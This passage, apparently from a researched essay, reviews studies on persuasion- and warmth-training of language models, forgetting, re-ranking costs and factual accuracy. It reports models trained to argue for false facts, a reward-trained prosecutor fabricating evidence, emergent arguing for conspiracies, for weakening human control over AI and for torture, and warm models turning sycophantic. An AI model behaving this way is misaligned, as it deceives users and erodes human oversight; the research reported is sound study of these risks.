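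More recent results mostly agree. Marek and colleagues found that adapters learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), where a Qwen model was trained on official medical guidelines, adapters lowered scores on outside tasks by 6.0 points, more than full fine-tuning did, and the largest gap was in instruction-following. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adapters caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in small models that classify text instead of writing it, though the adapted models still ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%.

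An adapter has the advantage of leaving the original model unchanged. A company that wants to sell can store the adapter as a separate file, load it for conversations on the sales page and leave it out everywhere else, so any harm to the model's other abilities is limited to those conversations.

With a drift penalty, the developer subtracts from the model's score during training an amount proportional to its divergence from the original model, so a change raises the score only if its benefit exceeds the penalty. The developer can also mix general text into the training data to help preserve the model's other abilities. Riemer and colleagues tried both methods, separately and together. The table shows gains in how closely the model's replies resemble a reference answer.

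| Training recipe | Points lost on six general tests | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With a weak drift penalty | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| With a medium drift penalty | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| With a strong drift penalty | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| With one piece of web text per example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With three pieces of web text per example and a weak penalty | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| With one piece of web text per example and a medium penalty | none | 1.5 |

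The strong penalty prevents forgetting mainly by keeping the model from learning the new task. But with the weak penalty and plenty of web text, the model learned the new task as well as it did without any protection against forgetting, and it kept most of its other abilities.

How much general text a developer needs is less clear. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that 1% was enough. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text and fitted a formula to the results:

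forgetting = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

Here D is the amount of new training text, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of original training text in the mixture, and the other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. In the formula, mixing in original training text has the same effect as enlarging the model. For a collection of company emails, B was 1,560, so mixing in 1% original text protected the model as much as making it almost 17 times as large.

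Bethune and colleagues measured how well the model still predicted its original training text, while Riemer and colleagues measured whether a finished assistant could still answer questions and follow instructions. An assistant could get worse at both of those tasks while predicting web pages as well as ever. This may explain why the first team found 1% web text sufficient, while the second still saw losses with one piece of web text per example.

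Few companies publish their original training text, but an outside developer may not need it to preserve a model's other abilities. Marek and colleagues taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. They penalised drift on passages the assistant had generated from only a start-of-document marker, which almost eliminated the decline on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Riemer's team had also tried self-written text but found it too repetitive to help, so the method seems to depend on getting varied passages from the model.

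### Three models trained to argue for false facts

None of those experiments involved training a model to persuade. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, and tested general knowledge before and after the training. The model had to convince a listener of something untrue, for example that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, when he had worked in Munich. It could use any of eleven tactics, including flattery, repetition and appeals to authority.

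The researchers set aside 3,000 facts for training and 1,919 for testing. For each training fact, they collected messages that had changed the listener's answer and messages that had not, and formed up to five pairs, each with one success and one failure. They then used direct preference optimisation on these pairs to train an adapter for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, making a single pass through the data.

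The knowledge test was MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used in the experiment on honest salesmen described earlier. Ju's team also measured persuasion under twelve prompts, one for each of eleven tactics and one that named no tactic. The last two columns of the table below summarise the twelve results.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Average change in persuasion success, in points | Prompts with improved persuasion |
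|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.23 | 66.60 | +4.5 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.20 | 71.21 | −1.5 | 4 of 12 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 66.92 | 66.88 | +1.6 | 11 of 12 |

The MMLU scores hardly changed, and Ju and colleagues conclude that the training improved persuasion without harming general ability. The Qwen result can't support that conclusion, because Qwen became slightly less persuasive after training. Its success rate fell from 44.35% to 40.75% when no persuasion tactic was named, and by more than 7 percentage points with appeals to authority.

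Llama is the better case because it improved under every prompt, though it gained only 1.25 points when the prompt named no tactic. Its largest gain was in flattery, where success rose from 20.84% to 33.51%. Some of that gain may come from reduced reluctance rather than new skill. Ju's team thought Llama's cautious safety training was limiting its performance, and later evidence makes this more plausible. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran an adapted version of the same false-claim test on fifteen models, which declined to support the claim in 12% to 84% of paragraphs, depending on the model. Models that declined more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.81. If training mostly made Llama more willing to argue for falsehoods, there is no particular reason to expect its knowledge to have suffered.

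The listeners were also language models, and simulated listeners vary widely in how easily they are persuaded. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the same persuasion method with the same model succeeded 37% of the time on one benchmark and between 89% and 100% of the time on three others. In Ju's experiment, Falcon won 68% of its arguments before any training, which suggests that its listener was fairly easy to persuade.

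Ju's team tested general ability only with MMLU. This was a sensible way to look for damage from arguing against known facts, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't require a model to write a program, follow a complicated instruction or hold a conversation. The largest loss in the Brazilian medical experiment was in instruction-following, which Ju's team didn't test. An unchanged average can also hide changes, since a model could forget a hundred answers and learn a hundred others. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, separately counts the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and those that changed the other way.

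Even so, the flat scores deserve some weight because they fit earlier findings about forgetting in general. Harmon found little forgetting when developers gave a finished assistant a small amount of further training. Riemer found much larger losses after teaching models to copy reference replies, whereas Ju's models learned from messages they had written themselves. Both experiments used the same learning rate, and Ju's adapters had a higher rank. The source of the replies might explain much of the difference, although the two teams also used different general tests.

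Reinforcement learning for persuasion should do even less harm to a model's other abilities, but evidence on this is missing. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on about 2,700 debates, with a reward for moving a simulated listener along a seven-point scale and a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Training raised the model's average effect over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and also improved its results with two kinds of listener not used in training. The paper's main text reports no test of general ability before and after training.

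### Persuasion measured on people

No one has fully repeated the comparison with human listeners, so the use of simulated ones remains a limitation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did part of it in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They asked 835 people in the United States for their views on ten questions, such as whether the country should ban fossil fuels or keep the penny. Each person then read a short text on each question and gave an opinion again. One group read neutral texts, while the others read arguments from a model, adapted to their age, politics and personal values.

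The experimenters started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained one copy further, first with supervised training on pairs of claims and arguments, then with preference optimisation on arguments that had changed more or fewer minds in earlier research.

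Supervised persuasion training made the model more persuasive. The trained model moved average opinion by 0.178 on the experimenters' scale, compared with 0.103 for the model that had seen only conspiracy material and 0.056 for neutral text. The two models differed by 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Preference optimisation added 0.03 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

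Dalmiere and colleagues found nearly the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their much larger British experiment, where supervised fine-tuning added almost nothing and a reward model produced the gain. The different starting points may explain some of this. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their persuasion-trained model with one that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so part of the gain could be a return to normal argument. Their preference stage reused the arguments from the supervised stage, with a learning rate ten times lower than the lowest they had tried before, so it may barely have changed the model. They note that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two stages are equally good.

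Their main text doesn't report a test of general ability either. To choose training settings, they had another language model label sample outputs as coherent or gibberish. That check would catch a model that had collapsed altogether, but a model can lose much of its mathematical ability and still write a coherent paragraph about the penny. Their recipe also looks riskier than Ju's, because it made ten passes over arguments that the model hadn't written. Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that a recipe like this needs a broad test afterwards.

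No published experiment appears to have measured how well a model persuades real people, along with a broad set of its other abilities, before and after persuasion training. The nearest substitute is the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, who tested all fifteen of their models on knowledge and reasoning and on instruction-following. Models that did well on these tests also tended to rank high on most of the tests of honest argument, with a correlation of 0.90 in the closest case. This fits the view that a model can be persuasive without giving up much general ability. But the listeners or judges were again machines, and the study compared different models rather than the same model before and after training. A capable model may persuade well and still lose some of its other abilities when its developer trains it to persuade better.

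### Why re-ranking can't cause forgetting

A company can avoid the problem by re-ranking, which leaves the weights alone. The assistant can't forget anything, however lopsided the reward model's taste.

Its behaviour does change, and by an amount that a company can work out in advance. Imagine every reply the assistant might give to the kettle question lined up from least to most persuasive, with a position u between 0 and 1. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere along the line. For the best of n drafts to land at u, one draft has to fall there and all the others below it, which makes the winning reply n × u^(n−1) times as likely as it was before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning replies gives the divergence from the original assistant:

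divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 12 drafts this is at most ln 12 − 11/12, or about 1.57 nats, and ties between drafts make it smaller. At that limit, a typical winning reply is about five times as likely as it would have been without selection, and no reply becomes more than 12 times as likely. Fifty drafts would raise the limit only to 2.93 nats, so the shop soon pays a lot for a little extra influence. These figures are for one turn. Over ten turns with 12 drafts each, the limit rises to about 16 nats, and the whole conversation can become one that the original assistant would rarely have produced.

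This method takes more computation because the assistant, although it reads the conversation only once, writes 12 replies for each one the customer sees, and the reward model has to score them all. If the shop now spends £1,000 a month on writing replies, that would rise to about £12,000, plus the cost of scoring. The shop would also need more hardware to write the drafts at the same time, or customers would wait longer.

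Re-ranking can also make answers worse without changing the model's knowledge. Suppose one draft in twenty contains a false statement about the kettle, and the reward model always scores such drafts highest. The chance that at least one of 12 drafts contains a false statement is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, so nearly half of customers would read one, compared with 5% without re-ranking. A real reward model wouldn't favor false statements so consistently, but any tendency to favor unreliable claims has the same effect on a smaller scale.

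To save money, the shop might train the assistant to imitate the winning drafts, so that it needs to write only one. This training changes the model's weights, which reintroduces the risk of forgetting.

### How far the habit of arguing spreads

Persuasion training may also change how a model behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with the product. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasion training on harmless subjects leads a model to argue about harmful ones without being asked. They took 1,294 arguments Anthropic had collected about everyday policy questions, removed the 280 that used deliberate falsehoods, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest.

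In a test of 600 claims, a simulated user said that he didn't believe each claim, and the model received no instruction to persuade him. The model argued for conspiracy claims 23% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. The rate rose from 59% to 72% for harmless matters of opinion, and from 25% to 33% for claims that favoured weakening human control over AI. The model never argued for plainly harmful acts before training, but did so in 4% of cases afterwards. When one user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong, the trained model replied that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

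The test counted attempts to persuade, as judged by another language model, so it doesn't show that anyone would have believed the arguments. It covered one small model and one set of training data. It also missed cases where the model argued against a claim, so the figures may understate how argumentative the model became. Chang and colleagues noticed that the original model usually mentioned several points of view, while the tuned one often picked a side.

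For a general assistant this is a fault, even if every MMLU answer stays the same. It also supports the market-restraint view's premise that a provider can't confine the damage to the conversations in which it wants influence. The effects of other training seem to spread much less. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that training meant to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

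The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Chang's model was trained on everyday policy and tested on a very different subject, conspiracy theories, but the format hardly changed, since in both cases somebody brought up a claim and the model responded. The experiment doesn't show whether the same model would have become pushy while correcting a spreadsheet. Claude is also far larger and has had much more training of other kinds, which may make any one habit less likely to spread. If habits don't spread easily, a company could more easily get a persuasive sales assistant and an even-handed general one from the same model. It could also easily miss an unwanted habit, because it would have to test the contexts in which the habit appears.

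Chang's team trained the model only on arguments. A developer could also include ordinary conversations in which the assistant sets out both sides, much as others mix in web text to protect general knowledge. It would be easy to test whether this would confine the model's arguing to sales pages, and the result would matter more to a provider than another unchanged MMLU score.

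## How persuasive power relates to factual accuracy

To find out whether a persuasive model says false things in an argument, researchers have to check its claims, because exam scores don't measure this. Hackenburg and colleagues did so for their British political experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of the claims, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with the model's. That is good enough for comparing large groups of conversations, though any single score could be wrong.

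The models' claims had an average accuracy score of 77, and 81% of them counted as accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the replies of two Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of the same two models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
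| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama-3.1-405B told to use made-up information instead of facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The instruction to use facts and evidence, which was more persuasive than any other prompt, similarly reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

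Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and tuning. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and 30.0% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The number of claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.5, so each conversation would contain about three times as many accurate claims as the average condition and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones.

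Supervised fine-tuning is the exception, in that it made the two Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. This may be because many of the conversations they learned to copy came from larger, more accurate models. They also had room to improve, since they started inside the frontier on the chart of persuasiveness against reliability.

The GPT-4o comparison is the most relevant to commercial models because OpenAI made the change itself, as part of its ordinary post-training. Outsiders don't know what the company altered between the two versions or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. A company can apparently release a model that is much more persuasive and much less accurate without intending either change.

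### Why more claims brought more false ones

Prompting the model to use facts persuaded people most. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The experimenters had expected some psychological techniques to do well. They tried storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out a voter's experiences, as campaigners do). Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

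The reward model was trained only to predict changes of opinion, but the replies it selected for the Llama models also contained more factual claims, by 1.15 per conversation. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among models that their developers had post-trained.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep making claims runs out of facts it can state reliably and turns to weaker material. The March GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. If the counts were exactly 10 and 25, the 10 claims at 78% accuracy would include about 2 inaccurate ones and the 25 at 62% would include about 9.5, so about half of the additional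 15 claims would be wrong.

That calculation assumes that the first ten claims stay as accurate as they were. The instruction might instead make the model less accurate from the start, and averages can't distinguish these two explanations. Comparing early and late claims within the same conversation would help, because accuracy should fall over the conversation if the model is running out of facts.

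### Whether the false claims do any persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that inaccurate claims come along with the extra information in persuasive responses, rather than adding to their persuasiveness. When they told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Conditions with a larger share of inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

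The fabrication test is weaker than it looks because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with twenty claims. A change that small would probably not have had a detectable effect on people's opinions, even if invented evidence were very persuasive.

More recently, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners could also hardly tell them apart, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate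 had a correlation of just 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

This evidence suggests that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. The by-product explanation is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that has run out of true claims can still become more persuasive by adding false ones. At 0.30 points per claim, a company that removed the seven or so inaccurate claims from a maximally persuasive conversation would lose about 2 of its 15.9 points. The real loss may be smaller, since the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts and later claims probably add less than earlier ones. A provider that sells to law firms would presumably accept such a loss, but an election campaign might not.

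Training can make the problem much worse. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The prosecutor model received a fixed list of evidence, so anything else it presented as evidence was fabricated. A second model played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in that probability.

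After 100 training steps, the average shift that the 4-billion-parameter model produced in a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. Its fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, tried in 1804 for killing a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, a model generated the unsupported claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The fabrication carried over to two tasks outside the training, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

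After adjustment for the strength of each case, the tactics most strongly associated with a shift in the juror's belief included fabrication and misrepresentation, as well as some legitimate tactics such as appeals to logic. The reward didn't distinguish deceptive tactics from legitimate ones, so training reinforced whichever the model found first. The juror was a language model, which may be easier to fool than a person. But a closed court record also limits the true material available, so AISI's explanation would predict a lot of fabrication in this setting.

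The trained models also became worse at recognizing fabrications. When Wei and colleagues showed them fabricated claims alongside the evidence, later versions accepted more of the same fabrications as true than earlier versions had. They did even worse when asked in the middle of an argument. So part of the increase was error rather than deliberate deception. The MMLU exam, the main check in earlier persuasion training, could easily miss this decline because it doesn't ask a model to compare its own statements with a document.

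### Ways of keeping the persuasion and losing the falsehoods

Costello and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model can persuade people and stay accurate. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. The model had no special instruction to be truthful in one experiment, but in the next the researchers told it to persuade using only accurate arguments. A Perplexity model with search checked the claims, and the table counts those that scored below 40 out of 100 as false.

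| GPT-4o's task | Change in belief, in points | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the theory | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Argue for it, using only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Argue against the theory | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Argue against it, using only accurate arguments | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds. Its power to debunk them hardly changed, and the small difference could be due to chance. The two experiments recruited participants separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the power to promote and almost none in the power to debunk.

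The number of relevant claims per conversation, averaged over both sides, barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, so the model probably didn't lose its influence by making fewer claims. The loss of influence seems to conflict with the finding that true and false claims persuade equally well, but the subject matter may explain the difference. On most questions of public policy, a well-informed advocate can find true facts for either side, so true and false claims can substitute for each other. But the same checker rated about 91% of the conspiracy theories false, and few true facts support a false theory. Requiring accuracy therefore weakens a persuader most when the truth is against him. For example, a shop that required its assistant to be accurate would lose few sales if its kettle was quiet but many if it was noisy.

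Even the accurate version moved people 4.6 points towards the theories, and the checker marked few of its claims as false. Checking claims one by one doesn't detect a misleading selection of facts.

Better models might reduce the trade-off because they have more true facts to draw on. The British experiments provide some support for this. Among open models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The pattern did not hold among models that companies had post-trained themselves. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points more accurate. In the 2026 experiments, where every model had the same instruction to provide information, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders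 and others were far less accurate. Post-training seems to matter at least as much for accuracy as how much the model knows.

Web search should also help, because a model that can look things up takes longer to run out of accurate claims. No published experiment appears to have measured the same model's accuracy and persuasiveness with and without search. The tools to do so exist, though, since both studies used search-equipped models as fact-checkers.

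A company could also use such a checker to screen drafts before the customer sees one. If all possible replies are ranked from least to most persuasive, the most persuasive of n random drafts ranks on average n/(n + 1) of the way up, or 92% for 12 drafts. If the checker rejects half of them, the most persuasive of the remaining six ranks at 86% on average, and writing 24 drafts instead of 12 makes up the difference. This works only if the accurate drafts are as persuasive as the others. If the most persuasive drafts are the false ones, as with the noisy kettle, no number of extra drafts will fully make up for losing them.

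Wei and colleagues tried to fix the problem in training by giving the model guidance on acceptable tactics, training it briefly on clean examples and subtracting points for misconduct. Combining all three gave a better balance than any one alone, and brought the small models to about the level of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the same courtroom game. Teaching a model to recognise fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. A company that wants an accurate persuader probably has to reward accuracy, because a model that can recognise an unsupported claim can still be rewarded for making it.

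### Whether abler models persuade better

If persuasive power comes with general ability, a company can't easily sell one without the other. Hackenburg and colleagues tested part of this in Britain by comparing 17 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters up to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. A tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's first stage of training was associated with 1.59 points more persuasion. The increase was 1.83 points among open models given the same conversational training, and 0.32 points among the companies' own models, with a margin of error from −1.18 to 1.85 for the latter.

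On that trend, a model with a hundred times the computation of the largest tested would gain 3.19 points. GPT-4o gained 3.50 points between two versions that were probably the same size. Computation is only a rough measure of ability because post-training also makes models more capable, so the modest effect of scale doesn't show that ability matters little.

The 2026 experiments compared the persuasiveness of models with that of skilled people. The models had no persuasion training and were only prompted to provide information. They changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They also outperformed 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics,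 been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When it was limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was almost exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well they felt understood.

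The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness, however. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterward. They were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims, so something else they did must have helped persuade people.

The result favours the view that persuasive power takes little away from general usefulness, because customers already pay for speed, length and a broad stock of facts. Models show the same habits when nobody asks them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. That total means little, because their list of techniques is broad enough to include encouragement and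 logical argument. The comparison with people is more informative. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of popular Reddit comments on the same topics.

It is less clear whether the ability to change opinions carries over to sales. In another of the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while people approached by canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 7 pence more. The prompt was different in this experiment, with instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. If selling is more like asking for donations than changing opinions, a shop may gain less from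 making many claims, and so have less reason to risk inaccurate ones.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Persuasion that makes people more accurate

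Persuasion can also correct mistakes. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz that paid people for right answers. As people chose between two answers to each question, a chat partner argued for one of them, which was randomly assigned to be right or wrong. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

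People got 70.2% of the quiz right on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answers, and 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. In a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3, honest persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5. Both models lowered accuracy by misleading people more than they raised it by helping them, partly because scores that start at 70% or 75% can fall further than they can rise. A model that argued for right and wrong answers equally often would have left people slightly worse informed than no model at all.

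The quiz also gives some evidence that deception becomes less effective over time. At first, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came almost entirely from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people had firmly stuck to a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people learn to discount an unreliable model. But people can only learn this if they already know some of the answers, and they usually ask an assistant about things they don't know.

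Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers have often heard the official account and rejected it. Earlier research had found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced such beliefs, including the belief that the moon landings were fake. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. These averages are too similar to show which was more persuasive, but debunking shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for promotion. Debunking also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promotion had little effect.

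After the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. This more than reversed the effect, lowering belief by 19.2 points to nearly 6 points below where it had started.

Some AI safety researchers propose debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each tries to win. They expect opponents to expose false claims, which would give the honest side an advantage and make more persuasive debaters more helpful to the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which Moore and colleagues cite, reports this effect. If it holds generally, persuasion training and accuracy can support each other, provided that the other side has an equally good advocate. A shop's assistant has no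 opponent, so customers would benefit in the same way only if the shop let a second assistant argue against a purchase or the customers brought their own.

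## What warmth and flattery do to reliability

A company that wants customers to come back can make its assistant pleasant to talk to without teaching it to argue. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim for some warmth in their general assistants, and companion apps such as Replika depend on it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*, tested how training a model to sound friendlier and more empathetic affects its answers.

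The study didn't measure whether the warm models changed more minds or kept people talking for longer, so it doesn't show how persuasiveness itself affects a model's usefulness. But it measured general ability and reliability separately, in the same models, before and after the same training, which the persuasion experiments have not done.

### Teaching five models to sound warm

The researchers started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, coding, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, and the researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

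An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for GPT-4o. They were to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and encouragement, and use "we" to create closeness, while keeping every factual detail, equation and line of code unchanged.

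Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. An automatic score of warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

The researchers tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They reworded the medical questions as a relative might ask them, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and the answers were marked by GPT-4o, whose marking was checked against that of humans.

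Each question also appeared with an added remark about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. Every version appeared with and without a wrong belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." That made 18 versions of each question and about 440,000 answers.

### How many more mistakes the warm models made

Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were on the same questions.

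| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors, in points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.42 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so the result for emotion comes mainly from sadness. On plain questions, errors rose by 8.6 points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The disinformation set had the largest relative increase because the original models rarely got those questions wrong.

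Extra deference to the user's belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points, because the warm models already made about 7 more mistakes per hundred questions when the user expressed no opinion. In one example, a user asked whether the moon landings were real without suggesting an answer. The original model said that they were and that the evidence was overwhelming, while the warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there".

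The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 points, but none of the averages in the table comes near 30, and most are below 10. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at that range, which presumably describes particular models on particular question sets in the harder versions. Losses did vary widely between models, and were far larger for Qwen than for GPT-4o. The average of 7.43 is the better measure of how the training affected answers to ordinary questions.

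News reports may have added to the confusion. The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", in per cent rather than percentage points. The average relative increase in the study was 60.3%, so readers who take the press release's figures as written will underestimate the typical loss in reliability, while those who take them as percentage points will overestimate it.

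### Why the usual tests missed the loss

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A company that checked only these two scores could have released the other four without noticing anything wrong.

This is good evidence for the hidden-cost view, whose second premise is that standard tests leave out the conversations in which a tuned model fails. But a developer could have found part of the loss by asking ordinary questions and letting the model answer in its own words. TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA are also popular tests, and the warm models did worse on them even when the user expressed no feelings or opinions. A further loss of about 4.5 points appeared only when the user expressed sadness.

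The answer format may explain the difference. On a multiple-choice exam, the model answers with a letter, so it can't soften a correction or mention that opinions differ. But MMLU also covers different subjects from the other sets, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask the same questions in both formats. They leave open which features of a task make the problem appear.

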